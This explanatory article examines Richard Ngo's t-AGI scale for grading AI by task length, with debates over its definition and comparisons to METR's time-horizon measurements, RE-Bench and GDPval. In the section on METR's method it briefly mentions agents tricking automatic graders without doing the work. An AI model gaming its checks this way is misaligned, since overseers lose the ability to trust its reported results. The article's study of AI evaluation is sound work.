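# Richard Ngo's t-AGI framework: grading AI by the length of task on which it beats human experts

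## What t-AGI means and how the scale works

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats humans across most cognitive work, though definitions differ. In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed replacing that single threshold with a scale he called t-AGI, where *t* stands for time. A system's grade is the most time that human experts can be given for each task and still do worse than the system.

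Ngo objected that the usual yes-or-no threshold for AGI becomes less useful as AI approaches it. The threshold doesn't distinguish a system that can barely label a photograph from one that can do most of a lawyer's work, if both fall short of it. People also cannot agree on whether a system near the threshold has crossed it. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Around the end of 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 met that definition or came close. Many people who work on AI risk disagreed, and a New Year's post in Ajeya Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, called for clearer milestones regardless of who was right. Helen Toner (2026), in *The term AGI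 is almost useless*, traces the problem back to 2022, when ChatGPT proved to be clearly general but well short of human level in most ways.

Ngo worked on OpenAI's governance team when he wrote his proposal. He had joined the company in 2021, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. Before that, he was a research engineer at DeepMind. He later told the podcast host Steve Hsu that he had been trying to work out what people mean by AGI since his DeepMind days, when he found people more confused about it than he had expected.

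Ngo's post, *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, appeared on 4 May 2023 and condensed two Twitter threads. The one containing his predictions is from 28 March 2023. A page on the betting site Manifold, *Neural Nets will beat any human on computer tasks*, links to that thread, and the date comes from the number in the tweet's address, which encodes the time of posting. The date fits Ngo's remark that the end of 2025 was 2.75 years after the thread. He gives no date for the other thread.

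The idea predates both threads. Ngo says he had formulated it two years earlier but never shared it widely, and that it had since proved useful for describing events. He also acknowledges selection bias, since he would not have published the framework if he had changed his mind about it. His experience over those two years should therefore carry very little weight with other people, though it may carry some with him.

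Some readers treated the scale as a single threshold for AGI. Within weeks, The Memo (2023), an AI newsletter, summarized the post as a researcher saying that full AGI was two years away. Ngo had listed some things he expected AI to do by the end of 2025 and others at which he expected the best humans to still be ahead.

### The definition, piece by piece

A system is a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* for the task.

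"Most cognitive tasks" excludes manual labour and allows for exceptions. If the definition said "all", a single odd case would be enough to defeat it. Traders on the Manifold page ran into this problem with one of Ngo's forecasts, which he had worded as beating "any human" on "any computer task" of a certain kind. One trader proposed the task of typing your best guess at the US president's current location, at which no neural net is going to beat the president. Under "most", failing that one task would not disqualify a system.

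Ngo compares AI with "most human experts" because laypeople have so little experience of most tasks. Whether a program beats "most humans" at chess depends largely on people who have hardly played, and Ngo considers that comparison neither well defined nor relevant. He doubts that the exact cut-off for an expert will make much difference. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a July 2025 post that links to Ngo's, objects to definitions that most people would fail, and one commenter there suggested the median human after training as the standard. That might change Ngo's scale less than it seems to, since a person who has trained for a task has the experience he wanted from experts. Still, the objection shows that the label "AGI" is odd at the upper levels of the scale, where a system would outperform most specialists in most fields, which no single human can do.

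The time limit applies only to the human. Ngo made this explicit in the comments under his post, in an exchange with Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher. Byrnes pointed out that the physicist Ed Witten could use intuitions built up over many years to give snap answers to string theory questions far beyond any AI of the day. Ngo thought that one would have to cherry-pick the questions. Byrnes replied that the human could do the picking if the task was to give a string theory question that no AI could answer, along with its answer. Ngo responded that an AI could just as well pose a question that no human could answer in one second, such as a maths problem too long to do that fast. Byrnes called that cheating, because a model that fails on Witten's question after five minutes will probably still fail after a thousand years. Ngo replied that the whole point of the framework was to compare what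 AI can do "in any amount of time" with what humans can do in a limited time.

"Task length" always means the time a skilled human needs. If a system spends a week on a report that an expert writes in an hour, and its report is better, it beats the expert at one hour. If it produces a worse report in two seconds, its speed doesn't count in its favor. This is easy to get wrong, as the explainer *What is the t-AGI framework?* does when it gives the expert and the AI one second each. A slow, careful system could pass Ngo's test and fail that one. Byrnes's example also shows that the human's time is counted only from the start of the task, so it excludes Witten's decades of preparation.

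Ngo's grade also doesn't depend on how many copies of a model run, or for how long. He thinks a principled measure would be the fraction of the world's computing power that the task uses, but he expects the bottleneck to be doing the task at all. Once a system can do it, he says, that fraction will almost always be negligible. One commenter suggested adding two numbers to the grade, the watts a system draws and the hours it runs. These seem useful for judging whether an employer would use the system, since a system can earn a grade and still cost more than the expert.

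### The six levels

Ngo describes six values of *t* and gives examples of what a system would have to beat humans at for each.

| Level | Some of Ngo's examples |
|---|---|
| 1 second | answering trivia quickly; recognising objects in images; telling whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | answering questions about a short text or video; looking up facts; blurring an image in Photoshop |
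| 1 hour | sitting exams; writing short articles; diagnosing patients |
| 1 day | negotiating business deals; developing new apps; reviewing scientific papers |
| 1 month | founding a startup; writing a new operating system; making novel scientific discoveries |
| 1 year | basically everything |

The levels are example points on a continuous scale, so a 10-minute AGI or a 1-week AGI makes just as much sense. The units are rough. Ngo does not specify whether a day means 24 hours (86,400 seconds) or an eight-hour working day (28,800 seconds). In a reply to a commenter, he put a day at 10,000 seconds, which is closer to the working day.

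The definition also doesn't quite match its examples. Taken literally, it uses the same pool of cognitive tasks at every level and changes only how much time the experts get. At the 1-second level, each expert would have one second to write an operating system, and the AI would win by producing anything at all. The examples suggest a more sensible reading, in which each level includes only tasks that take people about that long. Most readers seem to have understood the definition this way, and the calculations below use the same reading.

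### Past the human range

Ngo expects AI systems to do much more than beat most experts. He predicts that, for any *t*, the first 100t-AGIs will be far better than any human on tasks of length *t*. He doesn't argue for this, but one argument is that extra time improves the work. Suppose a 100-minute AGI gets a question that experts normally have one minute to answer. If it can match an expert who spends 100 minutes on the question, checking sources and redrafting, then an expert with one minute has little chance of beating it. The argument is weaker for tasks where extra time helps less. Extra time helps a lot with writing a legal opinion, but hardly at all with recognising a cup in a photograph, so a 100t-AGI might be no better than anyone else at the latter.

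To describe performance above the human range, Ngo adds a second number. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of *n* humans working together on tasks for time *t*. This standard is stricter, since a (1 hour, 1)-AGI has to beat every individual at one-hour tasks, while a plain 1-hour AGI has to beat only most experts. Ngo usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, a system that outperforms all of humanity working together for a year.

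A commenter objected that eight billion people cannot in practice collaborate on one task for a year, and asked how anyone would measure such a thing. The commenter is plainly right about testing, since nobody will ever run the comparison. Nobody knows how well humanity would do if it tried, either, because most of the effort might go into coordination. The definition can still set a lower bound. A group of eight billion can leave nearly all of its members idle, so its best result is at least as good as that of the best laboratory or company within it. A system that loses to a good research institute over a year is therefore not superintelligent in Ngo's sense. The same commenter wondered whether the standard should be exceptional people such as Einstein. With *n* at eight billion, the human team already includes every living person of that ability.

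### Grading an uneven system

For example, a hypothetical system might beat most experts on 90% of one-minute tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks and 40% of one-day tasks. It beats them on more than half of the tasks at one minute and one hour, but not at one day. This makes it a 1-hour AGI, even though it falls short on about a third of one-hour tasks and succeeds on many one-day tasks.

The cut at one half is an inference from the word "most". One commenter asked whether a system had to reach the 99th percentile of humans or the 50th on each benchmark, and how many benchmarks it had to pass. The answer came back that the definition sets both thresholds at 50%. In symbols, let $p_i(t)$ be the share of experts with time *t* whom the system beats on task *i*, and let $w_i$ be the weight of that task, with all the weights adding up to 1. The system is a t-AGI if

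$$\sum_{i:\,p_i(t)>1/2} w_i > \frac{1}{2}.$$

The grade is coarse because it depends only on whether a system beats most experts on most tasks. A system passes if it beats just over half the experts on just over half the tasks and nobody on the rest, although it would lose to a randomly chosen expert on a randomly chosen task nearly three times in four. A system that beats every expert on exactly half the tasks and exactly half the experts on the others would win such a contest three times in four, but it fails because it doesn't beat most experts on more than half the tasks.

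The same commenter had two practical worries. First, AI systems are very good at learning to pass any particular test, so leaked questions would make the grade unreliable, and the test would need questions newer than the system's training data. Second, some long tasks depend on circumstances as much as on skill. A startup's success depends on its product, market and timing, so an AI could run a company better than human founders would and the company could still fail.

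Another commenter liked t-AGI for a single task or benchmark but asked what to call a system that is a 1-second AGI at some tasks and a 1-day AGI at others. Such unevenness is normal for AI. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), describes current abilities as very jagged, superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others. The word "most" in the definition handles unevenness across subjects at a single time limit, since we can count the tasks on which the system beats experts, but counting is not enough if a system passes at a longer time limit and fails at a shorter one.

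Suppose a system beats most experts on 45% of one-second tasks and 60% of one-hour tasks. It might be a model that writes excellent exam answers but is poor at recognising what is in a picture. If each length is judged separately, the system's grade is the highest level it passes, so it is a 1-hour AGI even though it is not a 1-second AGI. If a grade also requires passing at all shorter lengths, the system gets no grade, because it fails at one second. Ngo's wording permits both readings. The commenter who asked about uneven systems was told that *t* is the *first* value at which a system reaches expert level on most tasks. That doesn't help much, because every system that passes at one second would be graded a 1-second AGI, even if it also passed at longer lengths. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who discussed the scale with Ngo under the post, used the cumulative reading with a stricter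 standard than Ngo's. He took a system at a given length to be able to do "pretty much all" relevant intellectual tasks of that length or less.

Ngo's expectations fit the cumulative reading better. An hour is 3,600 seconds, so by his 100t rule a 1-hour AGI should be far better than any human at one-second tasks. The hypothetical system would be a counterexample to that rule. If both time limits applied to the same pool of tasks, such a system could not exist, because experts who win with one second would also win with an hour. If such systems are rare, the two readings agree in practice.

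The choice of tasks is harder to dismiss. Suppose that half of the one-hour tasks given to the system that scored 65% were programming, where it beat most experts on 90% of tasks, and half were other work, where it did so on 40%. If programming made up only a tenth of the sample, the same system would score 45% and no longer be a 1-hour AGI. It qualifies only if programming makes up more than a fifth of the sample, and no weighting is obviously right. Tasks could be weighted by how many kinds there are, by the hours people spend on each, or by what employers pay for them, which is closer to OpenAI's charter.

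*What is the t-AGI framework?* notes that there is no agreed list of cognitive tasks. The reply about the "first" value of *t* conceded the same ambiguity and suggested a fixed protocol for drawing task descriptions from a language model. That would at least give everyone the same list, but it would probably weight tasks by how much people write about them online, which would favor programming.

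## Why longer tasks should be harder for AI

Ngo's scale is useful for forecasting only if AI systems reach its levels roughly in order. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, he gives five short reasons, which he calls intuitions, to expect that they will.

Ngo's first reason is that longer tasks require more coherence over time, which means keeping many steps of work directed at one goal and correcting errors along the way. He says humans still struggle with this, even though he assumes evolution selected strongly for it. If people are still this unreliable after so much selection, AI developers shouldn't expect coherence to come easily.

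One commenter asked whether our ancestors ever needed to stay coherent for more than a day. Another answered that they had to plan months ahead where to live, where to hunt and how to raise children. Someone then replied that evolution had indeed favored stable attitudes, attachments and long-term memory, but had had only about 50,000 years to shape the ability to do months of abstract work, as modern experts do. That seems right, and it weakens Ngo's first reason. If evolution barely selected for month-long projects, human lapses on them are poor evidence of how hard it is for developers to train AI directly for such projects.

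Ngo's second reason is that long tasks take a model further from its training data. A language model learns mostly from text that people wrote. After hours of work on a task, its input consists largely of its own earlier output, along with half-finished files and error messages, little of which resembles that text. Ngo thought this was already a major bottleneck in 2023.

Long tasks also take more computing power to train on. Here Ngo cites Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, which estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy. One of its main variables is "horizon length", the amount of experience a model must go through before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, that might be a second of reading. For running a company, it might be months. Roughly,

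$$\text{training compute} \approx \text{compute per second of experience} \times \text{horizon length} \times \text{number of samples}.$$

If the model and the number of samples stay the same, lengthening the horizon from one second to one hour multiplies the computation required by 3,600. The main question is whether a model needs that many long samples. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected skill on short tasks to carry over to long ones after a little fine-tuning, guessed a total of about 10<sup>29</sup> arithmetic operations. He thought Cotra and others had in mind about 10<sup>36</sup>, ten million times as many.

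The fourth reason is that training on longer tasks takes more calendar time. If every attempt takes a month, trainers can run only twelve in a row each year. They can run many copies at once, but they still wait a month for the first result. This matters less for work done entirely on a computer. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reports on its regularly updated page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that they complete. The delay is harder to avoid when a task depends on slow physical processes, as in a drug trial.

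Lastly, Ngo saw some reasons to think current architectures were badly suited to long tasks, but he put little weight on this because he expected researchers to find fixes.

In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents solved 20–40% of its short tasks and none of its long ones. A commenter on Ngo's post cited this as evidence for the framework. The result is now only of historical interest, and it couldn't show why the agents failed, since long tasks may contain harder steps.

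### A constant risk of failure

There is a simple way for length to matter even if no single step is hard. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent runs the same risk of ruining the task in every minute of work, with minutes counted in human time. Its chance of success is then

$$P(\text{success}) = 0.5^{\,t/h},$$

where *t* is the task length and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, METR's estimate of the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 84% of 15-minute tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks. The model also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't just do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

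Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, fitted this curve to METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. He judged by eye, without a formal comparison, that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter. He left open whether the pattern holds for other kinds of task.

If the risk is constant, as the model assumes, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon. *tdko's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Given that 50% horizon, the model predicts an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes.

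For one model, this could easily be noise, since the confidence interval for the 25-minute estimate ran from 8 to 65 minutes. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, also found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, so the gap isn't unique to GPT-5.

Perhaps the risk falls as a task goes on. Ord came round to this view in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits Gus Hamilton, who had refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the risk change:

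$$P(\text{success}) = 0.5^{\,(t/h)^k}.$$

If *k* is 1, an agent's risk of failing in the next minute stays constant throughout a task, and if *k* is below 1, the risk falls as the agent gets further into the task. Every model had a *k* below 1, and most were near 0.6. GPT-5's ratio of 5.5 corresponds to a *k* of about 0.67.

For humans *k* was about 0.37, so people would do better on very long tasks, and worse on very short ones, than an AI with the same 50% horizon. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, whereas a constant risk of failure would give 6%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also notes that pooling stronger and weaker people would produce the same slow decline.

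Pooling matters for AI too, because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. METR found that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If GPT-5 had about a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, as the simple model implies, six attempts at one task would all succeed only about once in 64. Its success clearly depends a great deal on more than the task's length. Mixing easy and hard tasks would make the risk of failure appear to fall over time even if it were constant within each task.

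Some of the mismatch may come from METR's curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, which pushes 80% horizons down and 50% horizons up. For recent models, other reasonable modelling assumptions lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Lowering GPT-5's 50% horizon by 15% and raising its 80% horizon by 50% would bring the ratio to 3.1. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at 214 minutes on a larger set. The ratio of 5.5 is therefore weak evidence against a constant risk. The tasks on which GPT-5 always succeeds or always fails are much better evidence that one risk per minute doesn't fit every task.

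### Errors that lead to more errors

The same arithmetic works with steps in place of minutes. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct mistakes has an even chance of getting through 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of getting through about 138. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains on short tasks can hide large gains on long ones. They then tested whether accuracy per step stays constant.

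Their task needs almost no thought. The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Because the researchers supply both the knowledge and the plan, any mistake must come from carrying out the plan. All but the two smallest models they tested this way were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns.

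To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models did somewhat worse than at the start, so the length of the input was part of the problem. The more errors the researchers planted, the worse the models did. Models with more than 200 billion parameters did almost perfectly with a long, correct history, but planted errors still made them worse. Sinha and colleagues think this happens because a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

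This is close to the drift Ngo described, and the experiment also found a fix of the kind he expected. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. In a separate test, the researchers gave models many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 failed beyond six steps.

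When earlier errors make later ones more likely, the risk of failure should rise during a task, but Hamilton's fits show it falling. Both results can be true because an agent writing software can run its code, see that it fails and repair it, while the adding task counts any slip as a failure. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

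### Is length what matters?

Steven Byrnes doubted that a task's length determines its difficulty. His first example was Ed Witten's snap answers about string theory. He preferred a measure adapted from Cal Newport's *Deep Work*, which is the number of months it would take to train a smart recent graduate to do the task. By this measure, a one-second answer can be harder than a week of routine programming. For language models, he would replace the graduate with someone who has read the entire internet.

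Ngo replied that a graduate with no training could do many things that AI in 2023 could not, such as finishing a long video game, summarizing a whole book or spending a month planning an event. All of these would count as trivial by Newport's question.

Byrnes's main example came from his own work on a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. He puzzled over the device for a month or two until he had built a set of concepts for it. After that, he could immediately list the consequences of a change such as using a laser with lower peak power, even if the question had never come up before. Building the concepts was the hard part, because nothing closely similar existed on the internet. Ngo thought his scale already covered this, because a month of novel lidar research is a one-month task and so takes a 1-month AGI. He thought it would be unfair to compare an AI with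 an expert on the very questions that expert had been studying.

Byrnes then compared two one-month tasks. He thought AI might soon be able to summarize a 10,000-page book, if it couldn't already, but that language models would never be able to do a month of original lidar research, which would need new algorithms. Ngo conceded that AI would not master all month-long tasks at once. He claimed only that it would master them closer together in time than one would expect without his framework. He also thought Byrnes had underestimated how hard it is to summarize the book well. He expected AI to write a passable summary soon, but thought it would be significantly longer before it could beat what a median expert produces in a month, because the expert would explore how the book's ideas connect.

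"Forever" was a much stronger claim than one example could support, but Byrnes was right that tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty for AI, as Ngo conceded. METR deals with part of the problem by not counting 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, since many people could do them in parallel. A summary written chapter by chapter would not count as one long task either, though the kind Ngo had in mind would. This rule makes length a better guide to difficulty, but it adds a second condition, that the steps depend on one another.

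In *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025), Adam Scholl criticizes METR's measure because he doubts that length is one coherent quantity. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage. Scholl asks whether this makes Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand, persuading Vladimir Putin to end a war and discovering the laws of electromagnetism are hard in different ways, and he sees no reason to expect a common unit. He also cannot find a sense in which Isaac Newton's unusual productivity came from a long "time horizon".

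Some commenters answered that AI may have different bottlenecks from ours. Working memory explains much of the variation in human ability, but it might explain almost none among aliens with vastly more of it. Scholl agreed that AI minds may differ, but thought humans were still the main evidence about capable agents. Another commenter argued that shovelling takes a long time only because it is repetitive, whereas persuading someone takes time because you have to try approaches, learn from the failures and revise your picture of the person. The time roughly measures how much of this work you have to do. This is a good answer for many cognitive tasks, but it doesn't explain why an hour of such work should be equally hard in law and in physics.

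Others defended the measure as an observed pattern that needs no theory behind it, but the strength of the pattern depends on the tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excluded from its main analysis cases where human time predicted success too weakly for a horizon to be meaningful. That is a sensible rule for estimating horizons, but it means the remaining cases cannot show that task length matters everywhere.

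Scholl also argues that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities, because their tasks have precise success criteria that a computer can check, and developers can train on such tasks. The original METR paper found much worse performance on "messier", less structured tasks. However, commenters pointed out that the trend over time, which matters more for forecasting, was similar for messier and cleaner tasks, although none of METR's tasks were very messy.

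Most of these objections don't affect Ngo's definition. It excludes canal-digging as manual labour, and it doesn't require ranking Shannon against Amundsen, because it depends only on how many tasks of a given length a system does better than the experts. His forecasts also depend on longer tasks being harder for AI on average, which can be true despite many exceptions.

### Projects longer than a year

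Ngo's scale stops at one year. Some projects take people longer, and his example is the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He thinks such projects can almost always be split into subtasks that don't require the full context, even if that context often helps humans.

One reader objected that, at least in mathematics, finding the right way to divide a problem is often the hard part. The reader guessed that undergraduate-level reasoning at vastly superhuman speed would probably produce a 1-year artificial mathematician, but not a 50-year one. This is a serious problem for Ngo's claim, because nobody knows which lemmas to prove until a proof exists, and finding out may itself take more than a year.

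Even when it is clear how to divide a long task into parts, doing so helps only if someone can check each part. Suppose a three-year project has three one-year parts, each with an even chance of success. If errors surface only at the end, the project succeeds one time in eight. If each part can be tested and redone before the next begins, the odds are much better. Software can often be tested this way, but a flaw in a research direction may go unnoticed for years.

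Another commenter suggested that becoming an expert takes longer than a year and seems hard to split into shorter tasks. Learning higher mathematics from scratch or training as a surgeon takes years, and each stage builds on the one before. Ngo could answer that his framework doesn't count the time human experts spend training, so an AI may be trained beforehand too. That answer works for existing professions, but the commenter was thinking of future ones, for which there would be no training data. If an AI could do every current job but couldn't learn a new one, there would still be work for humans.

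## How METR's time horizon compares with t-AGI

In March 2025 METR turned the idea of grading AI by task length into a measurement, the 50% time horizon. METR noted in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that this measure was similar to Ngo's t-AGI. Both measure task length by the time humans take, but they cover different tasks and set different standards for passing, so a one-day horizon is not equivalent to a one-day t-AGI grade.

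### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts by paying skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times only, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task is two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that each task typically had about four attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

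An AI agent then tries every task, usually six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers at METR check for attempts in which the agent tricked the program without doing the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve for each model,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t,$$

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task length, and α and β are the two numbers that METR adjusts to fit the results. The curve crosses 50% where the right-hand side is zero, which makes the horizon $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. The value of β determines how quickly success falls off. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as METR roughly found in 2025, β is about 0.6, and each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 45%.

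The best models of early 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks that took people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that took more than about four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour. The longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR trusted this trend more than any single horizon, because even a tenfold error in the horizons, or 3.3 doublings, would shift a forecast by only about two years.

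Progress has been faster in recent years, and the estimate of how much faster depends on the tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the doubling times, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives in days:

| Models released | Original 170 tasks | Enlarged suite of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 | 196 (with the old scores for the earliest models) |
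| since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Even the larger suite soon became too easy. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR therefore built longer and harder tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days). This is close to the pace METR had already measured for models released since 2024, so it doesn't indicate a further acceleration. Cotra had guessed in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she called her software forecasts much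 too conservative, but this one now looks about right, allowing for the change of tasks.

### Why a 27-hour horizon is not a 1-day AGI

A 27-hour horizon is longer than Ngo's one-day level, whether a day means eight hours or 24. If β is still about 0.6, a model with that horizon should complete about 74% of METR's eight-hour tasks. But those are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whereas Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks.

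METR says that an AI with a two-hour horizon can't do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours. It expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, wrote in a January 2026 METR note that horizons in maths were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. If that gap still held, a model with a 27-hour software horizon would have a horizon of only 16 to 40 minutes for visual computer use. The gap may well have shrunk since, but we can't tell that from a software horizon.

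Models are also weak at some parts of AI research, particularly those that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. However, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

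The two measures also set different standards for success. METR's agents have to complete a task, while Ngo's system has to beat experts who have time *t* for it. On pass-or-fail tasks, this difference is smaller than it sounds. METR measures a task's length by averaging the times of people who completed it, so experts given that much time will finish in about half of their attempts, or fewer if we count people who never finish. A model is therefore roughly level with these experts at its 50% horizon, and ahead of them on much shorter tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks.

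Work that passes an automatic test can be worse than an expert's. METR found that the agents' performance dropped substantially when it graded their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. You also can't tell from a model's average success rate how many tasks it does better than experts. If a model always completes 45% of tasks and has a 20% chance of completing each of the others, its average is 56%. But if experts have a 50% chance of completing each task, the model beats them on fewer than half.

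Another difference is how well the humans know the project. METR's testers knew their field but had never seen the code, and METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who already worked on the project would be faster, so a 27-hour task might take them a day or less. Ngo doesn't specify which kind of expert he means, but he told Byrnes that it would be unfair to compare an AI with an expert on questions the expert had been studying, which seems to favor using newcomers as the comparison. People who know the project are the better comparison for predicting whether an AI could replace employees.

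The measures differ less in what they count as a long task. METR doesn't count a series of separate short problems as one long task. Ngo has no such rule, but his examples of long tasks, such as founding a startup, don't divide into independent pieces.

A 27-hour horizon is reasonable evidence that a model can beat most newcomers at one-day programming tasks with checkable answers. It doesn't make the model a 1-day AGI, because most one-day cognitive tasks aren't programming tasks with checkable answers.

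### Tests that compare AI with experts directly

RE-Bench, which Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR published in November 2024, was closer to Ngo's design. It gave people and AI agents the same time limits on seven open-ended tasks in AI research engineering, such as making code for a graphics chip run faster, and compared their scores. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

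RE-Bench follows the literal reading of Ngo's definition, in which the tasks stay the same and only the experts' time changes. In the one narrow field it tested, the agents of 2024 beat experts given two hours but not those given eight. The test was harder for the agents than Ngo's would be, because it also limited their time. Those agents are long obsolete, but the result is an early example of people gaining more than AI from extra time.

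OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, covers 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their real work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The tasks took an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts from the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, won or tied 48% of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

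Seven hours is nearly a working day, so GDPval comes much closer than METR's horizon to testing for a 1-day AGI. But a score of 83% doesn't show that an AI is a 1-day AGI, because the score includes ties as well as wins, and a win rate over all comparisons doesn't show on how many tasks the AI would beat most experts. GDPval's tasks also come with the necessary files and full instructions and end with a finished product, while negotiating a business deal, one of Ngo's examples at this level, involves another side that responds.

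Models do less well at work for a particular employer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. Since these models are newer than the ones with high GDPval scores, their weaker results are most likely due to harder work or a higher standard. But Epoch is only one employer, and its work is mostly research.

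### How reliable the numbers are

Kwa agrees with many of METR's critics that people read too much precision into its numbers. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He also warned against assuming that people can delegate every task shorter than a model's horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need around 300 highly diverse tasks at each length.

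Kwa also noted that METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. It is therefore unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or would need the feedback that a manager normally gives. The same uncertainty applies to Ngo's 1-month and 1-year levels.

Kwa still defended the long-run trend. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so moderate errors in human times barely change the slope. But he passed on a worry from his colleague Tom Cunningham about the 2025 speedup. METR had timed people on few of its longest tasks, and if it consistently misjudged the lengths of the rest, it could have misjudged how much progress sped up that year. The enlarged suite didn't fix this, because METR had human times for only 5 of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

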